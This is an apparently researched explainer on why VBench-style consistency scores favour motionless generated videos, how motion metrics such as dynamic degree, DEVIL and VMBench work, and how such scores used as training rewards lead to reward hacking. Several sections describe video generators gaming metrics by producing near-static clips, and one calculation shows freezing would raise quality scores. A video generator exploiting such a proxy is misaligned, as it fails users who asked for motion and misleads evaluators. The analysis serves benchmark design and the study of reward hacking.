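# Static videos, consistency scores and tracking rewards in video generation

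## Video generators, consistency scores and rewards

A text-to-video generator is an AI model that turns a written prompt into a short video clip. Researchers rate these clips partly by computer. Some of the computed ratings, called consistency scores, measure how little the look of a subject, a background or a whole scene changes over a clip. Researchers use them because generated objects often change shape or identity when they shouldn't. Their weakness is that a video in which nothing moves can also score well.

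Suppose a video generator is given the prompt "a dog running across a field" and returns five seconds of one sharp, well-lit picture of a dog on grass. The clip passes checks that the image quality is good, that every frame contains a dog, and that the dog and the field keep their appearance. It may even pass a check against the prompt. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well pictures match a text, compares single frames with the prompt. Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025) object in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* that it therefore captures what the frames show but misses how the video develops. If the picture shows the dog in mid-stride, every frame looks like a running dog. The clip fails only when movement is checked, either by measuring how far things travel between frames or by asking someone who watches the whole clip whether the dog runs.

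A near-static video is a generated video with little or no visible motion, whether or not the prompt asked for motion. Such a video can suit a prompt like "a dog asleep in a field".

### From noise to frames

Most current generators are latent diffusion transformers. The survey *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. An encoder compresses real training videos into latents, much smaller arrays of numbers that still hold the content of the clip. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, learns to produce such latents. A decoder turns the finished latents into pixels.

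To make a new clip, the generator starts from latents that contain only random noise. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which feed into the transformer's layers. The transformer estimates how to change the noise so that it looks a little more like the latents of a real video that fits the prompt. The program applies the change and repeats the process until the noise is gone, and the decoder then renders the frames. Systems of this kind process the entire sequence at once, according to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*, while other designs build a video frame by frame.

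Diffusion and flow matching are two ways of teaching the network this step. In diffusion, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, training gradually corrupts real data with noise, and the network learns to reverse the corruption. In flow matching, the network learns a velocity, which is the direction a half-noisy state should move at a given moment to end up as real data. The simplest version uses straight lines. Training blends random noise n with the latents x of a real clip to get m = (1 − t)n + tx, for some t between 0 and 1. The network sees m, t and the prompt, and training adjusts it until its output is close to x − n, which points straight from the noise to the clip. Generation then follows the learned velocity v in small steps, each time replacing the current state m with m + (step size) × v. *Diffusion Models* (2025) writes this in continuous form as the differential equation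 dX/dt = v(X, t).

Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) is a recent example. Its two models, with 3 billion and 29 billion parameters, use flow matching to make five-second clips with sound, and a final training stage reduces generation to ten network evaluations per clip. Alibaba's *Wan* (2025) is an open family of models with a similar general design. Anyone can download its weights, so outside researchers can use a Wan model as their base model, meaning the generator before they train it on a reward.

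The straight-line objective above has no term that requires the dog in the last frame to be the same dog as in the first. The network learns this consistency only to some extent, and it does so because real footage nearly always has it. How consistent the generated videos are depends on the training data and the size of the network, and consistency fails in hard scenes.

### How clips go wrong over time

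In generated videos, a character's face, body or clothing can change little by little until the character looks like a different person, which Li and colleagues call identity drift. Crowded scenes make this worse. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), for example, shows a cavalry charge in which the riders' identities blur together from frame to frame.

Objects also vanish, appear or turn into other things. *Dream2Flow* (2025), which uses generated videos to plan a robot's movements, reports two cases from one task, putting bread in a bowl. In one video, the bread turned into a stack of crackers. In another, a second green bowl appeared, and the robot, following the video, dropped the bread on the table.

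Other failures concern shape and space, such as walls that bend as the camera passes or a background that rearranges itself. *FVScore* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check sampled frames for defects. Its instructions list warping geometry as an object defect, and sudden appearances or structural changes as background defects. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026) reports that Google's Veo 3.1-Fast can swap an object's front and rear mid-video.

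Many long-video generators work in segments, each continuing from the last. *Helios* (2026) attributes their drift to training on clean footage but, in use, continuing from their own imperfect output, which lets small errors accumulate. The colors of a drifting video typically look normal at first and then shift sharply.

Change alone is not the error in any of these cases. When a dog turns its head, the pixels change, and when the camera pans left, it can reveal a tree. In the catalog of errors in *HALLELUAI* (2026), a paper on turning still images into video, an object's disappearance counts as an error only if the object was not hidden behind something and did not leave the view. A new object is acceptable if it enters the frame by plausible motion or because the camera moved. Human viewers allow for such changes without thinking. Automatic scores need the tools described below to do so,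 and the simplest scores don't account for these changes at all.

### The measuring tools

An embedding is a list of numbers that a vision model uses to represent an image or part of one. Similar images get similar lists, so two photographs of the same beagle have nearly the same embedding, while a photograph of a truck has a very different one.

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings. It treats each list of numbers as an arrow and depends only on the angle between the two arrows. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is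 the same. If the dog's embeddings in the first and fortieth frames have a similarity close to 1, a score based on this similarity treats the dog as unchanged.

Optical flow estimates how far each pixel's content moves between two frames. If the dog's ear shifts six pixels to the right, the flow at the ear is an arrow six pixels long that points right. Flow can be used to measure the amount of motion and to test consistency. Allen and colleagues explain one such consistency test, the warping error, in which a program moves the pixels of one frame along the flow and compares the result with the actual next frame, allowing for areas that have become hidden. Flow normally covers only neighboring frames, so it can miss a change that builds up slowly.

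A point tracker follows chosen points through the whole clip. Given a point on a dog's nose in the first frame, CoTracker, a widely used tracker, estimates where that point is in every later frame and whether something, such as a tree, is hiding it. These tracks capture much about motion but little about appearance. Allen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a clip of hands that look realistic in every frame, although the fingers morph in and out of existence. They trained a model on point tracks to reproduce realistic movement, and its failure to reproduce the fingers' tracks in this clip exposed the fault.

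A mask tracker follows a region instead of separate points. The usual example is SAM 2, from Meta. If a user marks the dog in one frame, SAM 2 outlines it in the others. A program can then cut out the dog and compare its embeddings across frames, leaving out the grass around it.

All of these tools are trained models, and they can make mistakes on generated video. When the bread became crackers in *Dream2Flow*, the tracking also failed. A track may be lost because the object changed, or only because it moved fast and blurred. A score that counts every lost track as a defect will therefore penalize some good motion.

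### From benchmark to reward

Evaluators use benchmark scores to compare video generators. They give several models the same prompts, run the same scoring program on every clip and average the results. VBench, the best-known suite for video, has separate scores for consistency and for motion. Scoring does not change the generators. If a score overrates static clips, the ranking will be somewhat wrong, and anyone who watches the clips can discover the error. *Motif-Video 2B* reports a similar problem in its own evaluation, where some faults that were obvious to a viewer barely changed the overall VBench score.

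A reward is a number that training tries to raise. The generator makes several clips for a prompt, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that clips similar to the high-scoring ones become more likely. Kandinsky Lab used 2,984 selected clips with captions for this stage, making several attempts per prompt and using more than one reward at a time. A score can also be used for guidance, which steers the generator while it produces a video, without changing its weights. A tracking reward is a reward computed from tracked objects or matched points in the generated video.

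The same scoring program can be used in a benchmark and in training, but its errors have different effects. An undeserved high score in a benchmark affects one number in a table, whereas in training it makes the next clips more like the one that got it, and the program then scores those clips too. If the clips with the least movement score best, the updates favor less movement for as long as that pattern lasts, even if nobody intends it.

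### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Economists met this problem long before video generators existed. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and, as the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart summed this up as a law, repeated in Goodhart (2006): "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the sake of control. (As a printed source for the quotation, Goodhart recommends a 1984 collection, which contains *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).)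 The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

Goodhart meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation, not on a theory. It doesn't specify when a measure will fail or how badly. Research on reinforcement learning has made the idea more exact under the name reward hacking, which means optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, called a proxy, until performance on the real goal is poor. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect bonus items and never followed the track.

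Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A policy is a way of behaving, which for a video generator means how it responds to prompts. A proxy P and a true reward T are hackable if there are two policies, a and b, such that P(a) < P(b) while T(a) > T(b). Switching from a to b would then raise the proxy score but make the real result worse.

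Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is incomplete but safe, since no plan that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the latter. Leaving items out of the proxy is safe as long as the omitted items together are not worth more than any single rewarded item.

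A consistency score fails this test on the running dog. Suppose policy a produces a dog that runs while its fur shifts a little from frame to frame, and policy b produces the still picture. Policy b gets the higher score even though the person who wrote the prompt prefers a, because the score leaves out the running, which matters more than the fur. The still picture is then a degenerate solution, an output that scores high without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

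However, a hackable proxy is not always hacked. Skalse and colleagues prove that if any stochastic policy is allowed, practically every proxy is hackable, apart from trivial cases such as a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Their definition therefore can't show which proxies will cause trouble in practice. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a more practical test. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and count it as hacked if optimization breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For video, this means comparing the trained generator with its base model on something other than the reward used in training. You can't detect hacking from the curve of that reward alone, because in a typical case of hacking the proxy and the true reward both rise at first,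 then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

There is some reason to expect that training a video generator on a consistency score will produce static videos. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists motionless clips among the known results of over-optimizing visual generators, along with blank images and blurred frames. According to Li and colleagues, pretrained video generators are often biased toward static scenes or very small movements before anyone has applied a reward, since a clip with little motion has fewer chances to go visibly wrong. Training on a consistency score could therefore produce static videos just by strengthening this existing bias.

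## Why a motionless video gets a near-perfect consistency score

*VBench* (Huang, He et al., 2023) divides the quality of a generated video into 16 dimensions, each with its own scoring program and about 100 prompts. Five of these dimensions concern change over time. Subject consistency, background consistency, temporal flickering and motion smoothness all give higher scores to steadier videos. The fifth, dynamic degree, instead measures the share of a model's videos that an optical-flow test classifies as not static.

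Putting a clip of identical frames into the formulas for the four steadiness scores shows what a motionless video gets on each.

### Comparing embeddings

For subject consistency, a vision model called DINO turns every frame into an embedding. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the embeddings of a clip with T frames, scaled to length 1, so that d₁ · d₂ is the cosine similarity of the first two. For each frame t after the first, the program calculates

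½ (d₁ · dₜ + dₜ₋₁ · dₜ)

and then averages the results over the T − 1 frames. A model's score is the average over its videos.

The formula compares each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it, because the two comparisons catch different errors. If a dog slowly changes breed over five seconds, neighboring frames look almost alike, and only the comparison with the first frame reveals the change. If the dog turns into a cat for one frame and back again, the similarity between neighboring frames drops twice.

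When all frames are identical, every embedding equals d₁, and the dot product of a length-1 embedding with itself is 1. Each frame therefore gets ½ (1 + 1) = 1, and the clip scores 100%. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so a moving video can at best tie with the still one, and only if the movement leaves the embedding unchanged.

Background consistency uses the same formula with embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so a still clip gets 100% here too. Both programs compute the embedding from the whole frame, so the dog and the grass affect both scores. The two scores differ only in the embedding model and the prompts.

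### Comparing pixels

The temporal flickering score falls when fine detail shimmers from frame to frame. The program computes the absolute difference between each pixel's values, which range from 0 to 255, in two neighboring frames. It averages these differences over all pixels, pairs of neighboring frames and videos from a model to get D, and the score is (255 − D)/255. When the frames are identical, D is 0 and the score is 100%.

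Any movement raises D as well. Suppose a running dog covers a tenth of the picture and the pixels there change by 40 levels per frame. Then D is 4 and the score is 98.4%, although nothing flickers. Huang and colleagues therefore score flicker only on still scenes, using prompts for static scenes and an optical-flow filter that discards any clip that moves anyway. To check that this doesn't distort the ranking, they asked people to judge flicker in still clips, calm clips and clips with a lot of motion. The models' win rates correlated at about 99% between any two of these sets, though only four models were compared.

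To measure motion smoothness, the program removes every second frame, and a frame-interpolation model reconstructs the missing frames from those on either side. The program then converts the average pixel difference between the reconstructed and removed frames into a score in the same way as D. Interpolation models assume that motion over a few frames is either steady or steadily accelerating, so they reconstruct a dog trotting at an even pace more easily than one that jerks about. In a motionless video, all the frames are identical, so the model only has to copy a neighboring frame. A perfect model would score exactly 100%, and a real one scores slightly less because it makes a tiny error.

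To estimate the highest achievable scores, Huang and colleagues searched WebVid-10M, a large collection of captioned videos, for clips that fit their prompts, and took two-second excerpts. The best excerpts reached 100% on subject consistency, background consistency and flickering, and 99.75% on smoothness, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.6 levels out of 255. An excerpt can reach 100% on consistency only if the embedding model represents its frames almost identically, so these top-scoring excerpts were presumably almost motionless.

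### Four generators in 2023

Huang and colleagues say they added dynamic degree because a completely static video can score well on the other four dimensions. They had found that some models tended to produce static videos even when the prompt described movement, which gave those models a noticeable and unfair advantage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeat the warning in *VBench++*, an extended version of the benchmark that added 32 models to the original four.

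The original four were open text-to-video models of the time:

| Model | Subject consistency | Background consistency | Flickering | Smoothness | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 92.19% | 95.42% | 97.64% | 96.47% | 42.22% |
| LaVie | 91.41% | 97.47% | 98.30% | 96.38% | 49.72% |
| ModelScope | 89.87% | 95.29% | 98.28% | 95.79% | 66.39% |
| VideoCrafter | 86.24% | 92.88% | 97.60% | 91.79% | 89.72% |

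VideoCrafter produced movement in nine out of ten videos and came last on every steadiness score. The models' rankings by subject consistency and by smoothness are both the exact reverse of their ranking by dynamic degree. Every prompt used for the subject-consistency and dynamic-degree columns describes something that can move, such as an animal or a vehicle, doing something. Even so, the flow test classed half of LaVie's videos and 58% of CogVideo's as static.

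Huang and colleagues suggest that LaVie scores high for background consistency and flickering probably because a model can "cheat" by generating relatively static scenes. The evidence for this is stronger for background consistency than it appears from the table. VBench calculates that score on a different set of prompts, which lead to calmer videos, and on those only 6.51% of LaVie's videos moved, compared with 51.63% of VideoCrafter's. The explanation is less convincing for flickering, because the filter had already removed the moving clips of all four models, so LaVie could gain little from static scenes. VideoCrafter's last place in the flickering column suggests that its videos were slightly less steady even when the scene was static.

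CogVideo had the best subject consistency and smoothness of the four models, but the worst aesthetic and imaging quality. It scored 7.70% on VBench's overall measure of how well a video matches its prompt, while the other three scored between 25% and 27%. Someone choosing by subject consistency alone would have picked the model that was worst at matching the prompt.

Still, a pattern across four models doesn't establish its cause. If motion and subject consistency were unrelated, four models would rank in exactly opposite order on the two measures one time in 24. The models also differ in design, size and training data. Even if the connection is real, it could arise because frozen clips raise the scores, because correct motion lowers them, or because moving clips contain more actual errors. Some evidence supports the last explanation. The models did relatively poorly on people and vehicles,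 where motion is complex and intense, across the measures, including the quality of single frames. Huang and colleagues think that poor modeling of motion distorts and blurs the pictures.

VBench's scores agree closely with human judgments, but the annotators were told to consider one dimension at a time and ignore everything else. A person asked only whether a dog keeps its appearance should prefer the frozen dog too. The agreement shows that VBench measures something close to what people mean by consistency, not that people would rather watch the more consistent video.

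### What correct motion costs

Correct motion changes how frames look, so it also changes their embeddings. A dog that runs toward the camera fills more and more of the picture, and after a long pan the last frame may have nothing in common with the first. The similarity between neighboring frames stays high, but the similarity to the first frame, which makes up half the score, falls.

Two invented five-frame clips show how this can go wrong. In one, a dog turns smoothly to face the camera and remains the same dog throughout. The similarity of each later frame to the first is 0.98, 0.94, 0.87 and 0.77, while the similarity between neighboring frames stays at 0.98. The averages are 0.89 and 0.98, and their mean gives a subject consistency score of 0.935. In the other clip, the dog is frozen for four frames and becomes a different dog in the fifth, with an embedding similarity of 0.80 to the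 original. Both averages are 0.95, so this clip scores 0.95, higher than the clip without an error.

The embedding of a real dog shifts as the dog turns, by an amount that varies from clip to clip, and the formula has no term that offsets correct changes in appearance. Footage of a real running dog contains no identity errors, so its entire shortfall from 100% comes from the dog's movement.

Using DINO makes it harder to keep motion from lowering the score. Huang and colleagues chose it because it was not trained to ignore differences between subjects of the same class. This makes it sensitive to changes of identity, which the score is meant to detect, but it can also make it sensitive to a new pose or angle. Cutting out the dog with a mask tracker first would remove the changes in the grass, but a change of pose would still affect the score.

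Small errors can also go unnoticed. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), which presents a rival benchmark, reports that VBench shrinks frames to 224 × 224 pixels before DINO and CLIP process them. At that size, a distorted hand in the middle distance covers only a few pixels, while a dog crossing the whole picture changes the embedding at any resolution.

### Freezing, moving slowly and moving well

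A generator can get a high consistency score by producing a motionless video, a video with very slow motion, or a video with free movement in which everything keeps its proper appearance. People who write prompts that call for action want the free movement, but they can't tell from consistency scores alone whether they are getting it.

Freezing is easier to detect than slow movement, because a measure of motion such as dynamic degree will reveal it. A slow clip may pass a test that only checks whether anything moves. *Streaming-AAA* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) may contain an example of this problem. Its system generates video of the game *Genshin Impact* in response to a player's controls. Compared with four rival systems, it had the highest subject consistency and background consistency but the lowest smoothness, at 0.982 against 0.983 to 0.988. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a plausible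 explanation, that the rivals move very slowly, while their own videos contain fast running and leaps off cliffs. They did not test this, and their comparison includes no measure of motion. The smoothness scores alone can't show whether the rivals move slowly or move at full speed and are slightly smoother.

Models with nearly equal consistency scores can differ a good deal in how much their videos move. *Flowing Fidelity to Detail for Efficient High-Resolution Video Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists VBench results for two sizes of the open generator CogVideoX. The smaller model scores 96.53% on background consistency and 58.33% on dynamic degree, while the larger one scores 96.52% and 70.97%. The larger model produced motion more often with almost the same background consistency, so a model can produce more motion than another without being less consistent, although the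 2023 table might suggest otherwise.

### Scores of current generators

Inbasekar and colleagues give a more recent picture. They took 50 demanding prompts, had six generators make one video for each, and ran the VBench programs on all 300 videos. Seven people compared the videos in pairs without knowing which model had made them, and cast 2,696 votes. The models below are in the order of the human ranking, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

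| Model | Subject consistency | Background consistency | Smoothness | Dynamic degree | Rank by VBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.882 | 0.929 | 0.983 | 0.880 | 1 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.981 | 0.900 | 4 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 0.875 | 0.928 | 0.971 | 0.960 | 3 |
| LTX-2 | 0.853 | 0.911 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 5 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 0.884 | 0.919 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 2 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 0.875 | 0.916 | 0.969 | 0.960 | 6 |

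Frozen videos were rare on these prompts. Even for the model with the least motion, 88% of videos contained movement. The old pattern of more motion going with lower consistency is still faintly visible in LTX-2, which had movement in every video and has the lowest subject and background consistency. Hunyuan doesn't fit the pattern, because 98% of its videos contained movement and it has the highest subject consistency and smoothness of the six models.

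Inbasekar and colleagues write that all three consistency scores have saturated near 0.97 to 0.99 for modern generators, so that noise decides the ranking. In their own figures, only smoothness is that high. Subject consistency lies between 0.85 and 0.89, and background consistency between 0.91 and 0.93. The six models they compare do score very close together, with the best and worst differing by 0.031 on subject consistency, 0.019 on background consistency and 0.018 on smoothness. In the game videos of Hu and colleagues, subject consistency is as low as 0.69 to 0.76, probably because a character who runs through a landscape soon leaves the scenery of the first frame behind.

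A handful of clips may account for differences this small. When Inbasekar and colleagues had a vision-language model answer detailed questions about the same videos, the six models' scores spread over five times as much of the scale for subject consistency and twelve times as much for smoothness. A wider spread doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. The human voters only chose the better video overall, so their votes can't confirm the new scores for single dimensions.

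VBench also combines its consistency scores, dynamic degree and several other scores into an overall quality score. In this study, the overall score put 11 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the human voters. Guessing would match 7.5 pairs on average, and with six models the correlation between the two rankings is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The WorldJen benchmark matched the voters on all 15 pairs.

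This result is less damaging to the consistency scores than it seems. Two of the four wrong pairs involve models that the human votes could not reliably separate either. The other two are clear errors, in which VBench ranked Kling below Wan v2.2 and Hunyuan. But Kling scored higher than Wan v2.2 on subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness, and ranked below it because of lower scores for dynamic degree, imaging quality and human anatomy. The consistency scores were so close together that the other components largely decided the ranking. Background consistency alone would have put 12 pairs in the human order, with one tie.

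The voters were also instructed to judge faithfulness to the prompt rather than visual polish, whereas VBench's quality score doesn't take the prompt into account. Some disagreement was therefore to be expected, and a study of six models can't show how much of it is due to the consistency scores.

### Frame rate and length

Adding frames to a video can also raise some of its scores without changing what happens in it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that VBench tends to favor higher frame rates. Their system, FlashVideo, makes six-second clips at 8 frames per second, so they used an interpolation program to bring the clips up to 24, for a fair comparison with models that generate at high frame rates. Objects in the clips move exactly as far as before, but smoothness rose from 97.01% to 98.89%, background consistency from 96.82% to 97.09% and the flickering score from 98.43% to 98.52%. Dynamic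 degree fell from 59.58% to 56.88%.

The formulas explain the direction of each change. At three times the frame rate, a dog moves a third as far between frames. Neighboring frames are therefore more similar, their pixel differences are smaller, and the flow test measures shorter movements. Background consistency rises only a little because half of it depends on comparisons with the first frame, and the end of the clip differs from the first frame as much as before. Smoothness rises the most because its test removes frames and reconstructs them with an interpolation model, and two out of three frames in these clips already came from an interpolation model.

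The gain in smoothness, 1.88 percentage points, is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six generators that Inbasekar and colleagues tested, although the prompts were different. Clip length also affects consistency scores. In that study, Veo's videos run for about eight seconds and the other five models' videos for about five, so Veo's subjects and backgrounds have more time to drift from the first frame. Veo's consistency scores may therefore understate how steady it is compared with the others.

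## How benchmarks measure motion and weigh it against consistency

A video that barely moves can score as high on consistency as one that moves well, so a benchmark needs a separate measure of motion. It also needs a rule for combining the two scores, because leaderboard readers usually want one number. That rule determines whether a generator's overall score rises or falls when its videos contain less motion.

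### How dynamic degree works

VBench computes dynamic degree by running RAFT, an optical-flow model, on each pair of consecutive frames. It then averages the largest 5% of movements. A video counts as moving if this average is above a threshold, and as static otherwise. A model's dynamic degree is the share of its videos that count as moving.

Huang and colleagues average movement over only the fastest-moving 5% of the picture so that small objects count. Suppose a bird covers 1% of the picture and flies 50 pixels per frame across an empty sky. The average movement is half a pixel over the whole picture, which is hard to tell from noise, but 10 pixels over the fastest 5%.

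The threshold has to grow with the video's resolution, since the same movement covers more pixels in a larger frame. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generators that predict what a robot's camera will see, adopts the 5% rule and sets the threshold for the average at 6/256 of the frame's shorter side. That is 6 pixels for a video 256 pixels high and about 17 for one 720 pixels high. The examples below use 17 pixels.

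### What dynamic degree misses

The 5% rule counts the bird's movement, but it also counts trivial movement. Suppose the prompt asks for a running dog, and the video shows a dog standing still and wagging its tail. If the tail covers 2.5% of the picture and moves 36 pixels per frame, the average over the fastest 5% is 18 pixels per frame, and the video counts as moving.

Dynamic degree also doesn't change when videos slow down, as long as their motion stays above the threshold. A video of a dog moving 60 pixels per frame gets the same result as one of a dog moving 20. A generator could slow all its videos to a third of their speed and keep a dynamic degree of 100%, while its consistency scores would probably rise.

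Optical flow doesn't distinguish between causes of change. When the camera pans across a dog frozen in mid-stride, every pixel moves. A melting face or a bending wall also produces flow. If the scene cuts abruptly to another, RAFT still matches content between the frames and can report large movements that never happened. The faults that consistency scores are supposed to catch can therefore raise dynamic degree.

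A video generator can score high on motion and still show the wrong action. In WorldArena, Shang and colleagues tested 14 generators on 500 videos of a simulated two-armed robot doing tasks such as stacking blocks. Each task has a reference recording, so they could check whether the robot's arm followed the right path. The generator Genie Envisioner had the second-highest motion score by the 5% rule, 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the lowest scores of all 14 for following the instruction, accuracy of the arm's path and physically plausible contact with objects.

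The four generators with the most motion scored between 0.07 and 0.16 on path accuracy. The four with the most accurate paths scored between 0.29 and 0.48, but their motion scores were middling or low. WorldArena nevertheless counts more motion as better for every video.

The same results show how much the ranking depends on which pixels a program averages. Shang and colleagues also report the mean flow over the whole picture, and Genie Envisioner came second to last on that measure. Resolution may explain part of the difference, because the whole-picture measure is in raw pixels and isn't adjusted for frame size. But a small area that moves a lot would produce the same pattern.

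### DEVIL: grading prompts by how much should happen

*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) was an early attempt at a better benchmark. For its protocol, DEVIL, GPT-4 sorted about 50,000 prompts into five grades, from nearly stationary scenes to extremely rapid change. Six people corrected the grades, and the final set has about 800 prompts spread evenly across them. VBench's prompts, graded the same way, lean heavily towards calm scenes.

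DEVIL also replaces the yes-or-no flow test with a graded score for each video. Some components of the score compare neighboring frames, for example by mean optical flow. Others measure whether the video repeats itself or how much its content varies across the whole video. The component weights are fitted to human ratings, which makes the protocol's correlation of over 90% with human ratings less surprising.

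DEVIL uses these scores to calculate three measures for each generator. The range is the difference in score between its calmest and liveliest videos, after removing the top and bottom 1%. Controllability is the share of prompt pairs with different grades in which the livelier prompt produced the livelier video. For quality, DEVIL divides the motion scale into 12 equal intervals, averages the quality of the videos in each, and then takes the mean of the 12 averages.

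This last step strongly penalizes freezing. A high score requires videos in every interval, which implies that an empty interval counts as zero. A generator that froze everything would fill only the lowest interval and could score at most 1/12, however clean its pictures were. A generator with a quality of 0.80 in nine of the twelve intervals would get 0.60. Controllability is easier to game, because halving the motion in every video would shrink the range but leave the order of the videos, and therefore the score, unchanged.

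DEVIL also measured how closely motion and consistency are linked in individual videos. Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of videos two measures rank in the same order, was −0.75 between motion and VBench's subject consistency. Ignoring ties, the video with more motion had the lower subject consistency in about 87% of pairs. Motion's correlation was −0.61 with background consistency and −0.55 with smoothness. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* takes this as a sign that generators "cheat" by producing videos with little motion for most prompts.

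However, some of this correlation is built into the formulas. One component of DEVIL's motion score measures how far the frame embeddings spread around their average. If the embeddings have length 1, that spread equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of frames. A video that scores high on this component must therefore have low similarity between frames, and VBench's formula measures nearly the same similarity. Because the two scores overlap, their correlation is weak evidence about how generators behave.

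### VMBench: following the subject

*VMBench* (Ling, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the motion of the subject instead of the whole picture. A detector finds the subject named in the prompt, a second program outlines it in each frame, and CoTracker follows points inside the outline. For each frame, the benchmark averages how far the points have moved, divides by a threshold derived from real footage for that kind of scene, and caps the result at 1. The mean over all frames is the perceptible amplitude score.

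Suppose the threshold is 10 pixels and a dog moves 4, 8, 20 and 0 pixels in four frames. The frames get 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 0, for an average score of 0.55. At half the speed, they get 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 0, and the score falls to 0.40. The score therefore reflects a slowdown that dynamic degree might miss, except in frames where the dog still moves at least 10 pixels.

Ling and colleagues designed the score to separate the subject's motion from the camera's, but the published formula does this only partly. It excludes the background and measures how far the subject's points move within the picture, so a pan across a sitting dog would count as subject motion. If the camera keeps a running dog in the center of the frame, most of the dog's points barely move, and the score would be too low.

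Even so, the perceptible amplitude score agrees with viewers better than the alternatives. Three experts rated 1,200 videos from six generators on five aspects of motion. The score's correlation with their ratings of how much the subject moved was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for RAFT's flow and 0.44 for the best of five vision-language models that answered the same question.

The experts' ratings also provide one of the clearest tests of the consistency scores. A score based on DINO embeddings, calculated as in VBench, correlated at 0.27 with the experts' ratings of temporal coherence, which it is supposed to measure, and at −0.46 with their ratings of the amount of motion. For CLIP embeddings, the figures were 0.28 and −0.43. On these videos, both scores correlated more strongly with lack of motion than with coherence.

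Human experts saw much less conflict between motion and quality. Their ratings of motion and of object integrity (whether bodies and objects keep a plausible shape) had a correlation of −0.18. The comparison is rough because integrity and consistency aren't quite the same. But if moving videos contained as many more errors as the embedding scores suggest, the experts would probably have noticed more of them.

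### Showing motion separately or averaging it in

The simplest way to use a motion score is to print it next to the consistency scores, as VBench does. A reader who sees 92% for subject consistency next to 42% for dynamic degree can tell that the high consistency may come partly from static videos. But readers have to weigh the scores themselves, and a table with 16 columns doesn't rank the models.

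VBench's overall quality score does the weighing with an average. It first puts each score on a common scale from 0 to 1:

normalized score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The maximum is 99.75% for smoothness and 100% for the other scores. Huang and colleagues estimated the minimum for the four steadiness scores by splicing together frames from real videos, which gave 14.62% for subject consistency, 26.15% for background consistency, 62.93% for flickering and 70.60% for smoothness. The minimum for dynamic degree, aesthetic quality and imaging quality is 0.

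The quality score is a weighted average of seven scores. Dynamic degree has a weight of 0.5, and the other six each have a weight of 1.

Normalization makes small differences in steadiness count for more. Smoothness has a range of only 29.15 percentage points, so one point of smoothness adds 0.034 on the common scale. One point of dynamic degree, at half weight, adds 0.005. A one-point gain in smoothness therefore offsets a loss of almost seven points of dynamic degree.

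Replacing every frame of each of LaVie's 2023 videos with a copy of its first frame would raise the four steadiness scores to their maximum, lower dynamic degree to 0 and leave the two picture-quality scores about the same. LaVie's normalized steadiness scores are 0.899 for subject consistency, 0.966 for background consistency, 0.954 for flickering and 0.884 for smoothness, which together fall 0.296 short of the maximum. Freezing the videos would add that amount to the sum and subtract 0.249, which is half of LaVie's dynamic degree. The sum would grow by 0.048, and dividing by 6.5 gives a gain of 0.7 points on a scale of 100.

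So freezing pays whenever the four shortfalls add up to more than half the dynamic degree. It would have paid for all four of the original models. The figures below are calculations made for this text from the published scores, not measurements of frozen videos:

| Model | Sum of the four shortfalls | Half the dynamic degree | Quality score | Quality score if frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 0.296 | 0.249 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
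| ModelScope | 0.365 | 0.332 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| VideoCrafter | 0.595 | 0.449 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| CogVideo | 0.330 | 0.211 | 71.9 | 73.7 |

VideoCrafter, whose videos had the most motion, would gain the most from freezing them. Including dynamic degree in the average reduced the gain from freezing, but a weight of 0.5 was too low to eliminate it. At full weight, freezing would have lowered all four models' scores.

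### The same average for current generators

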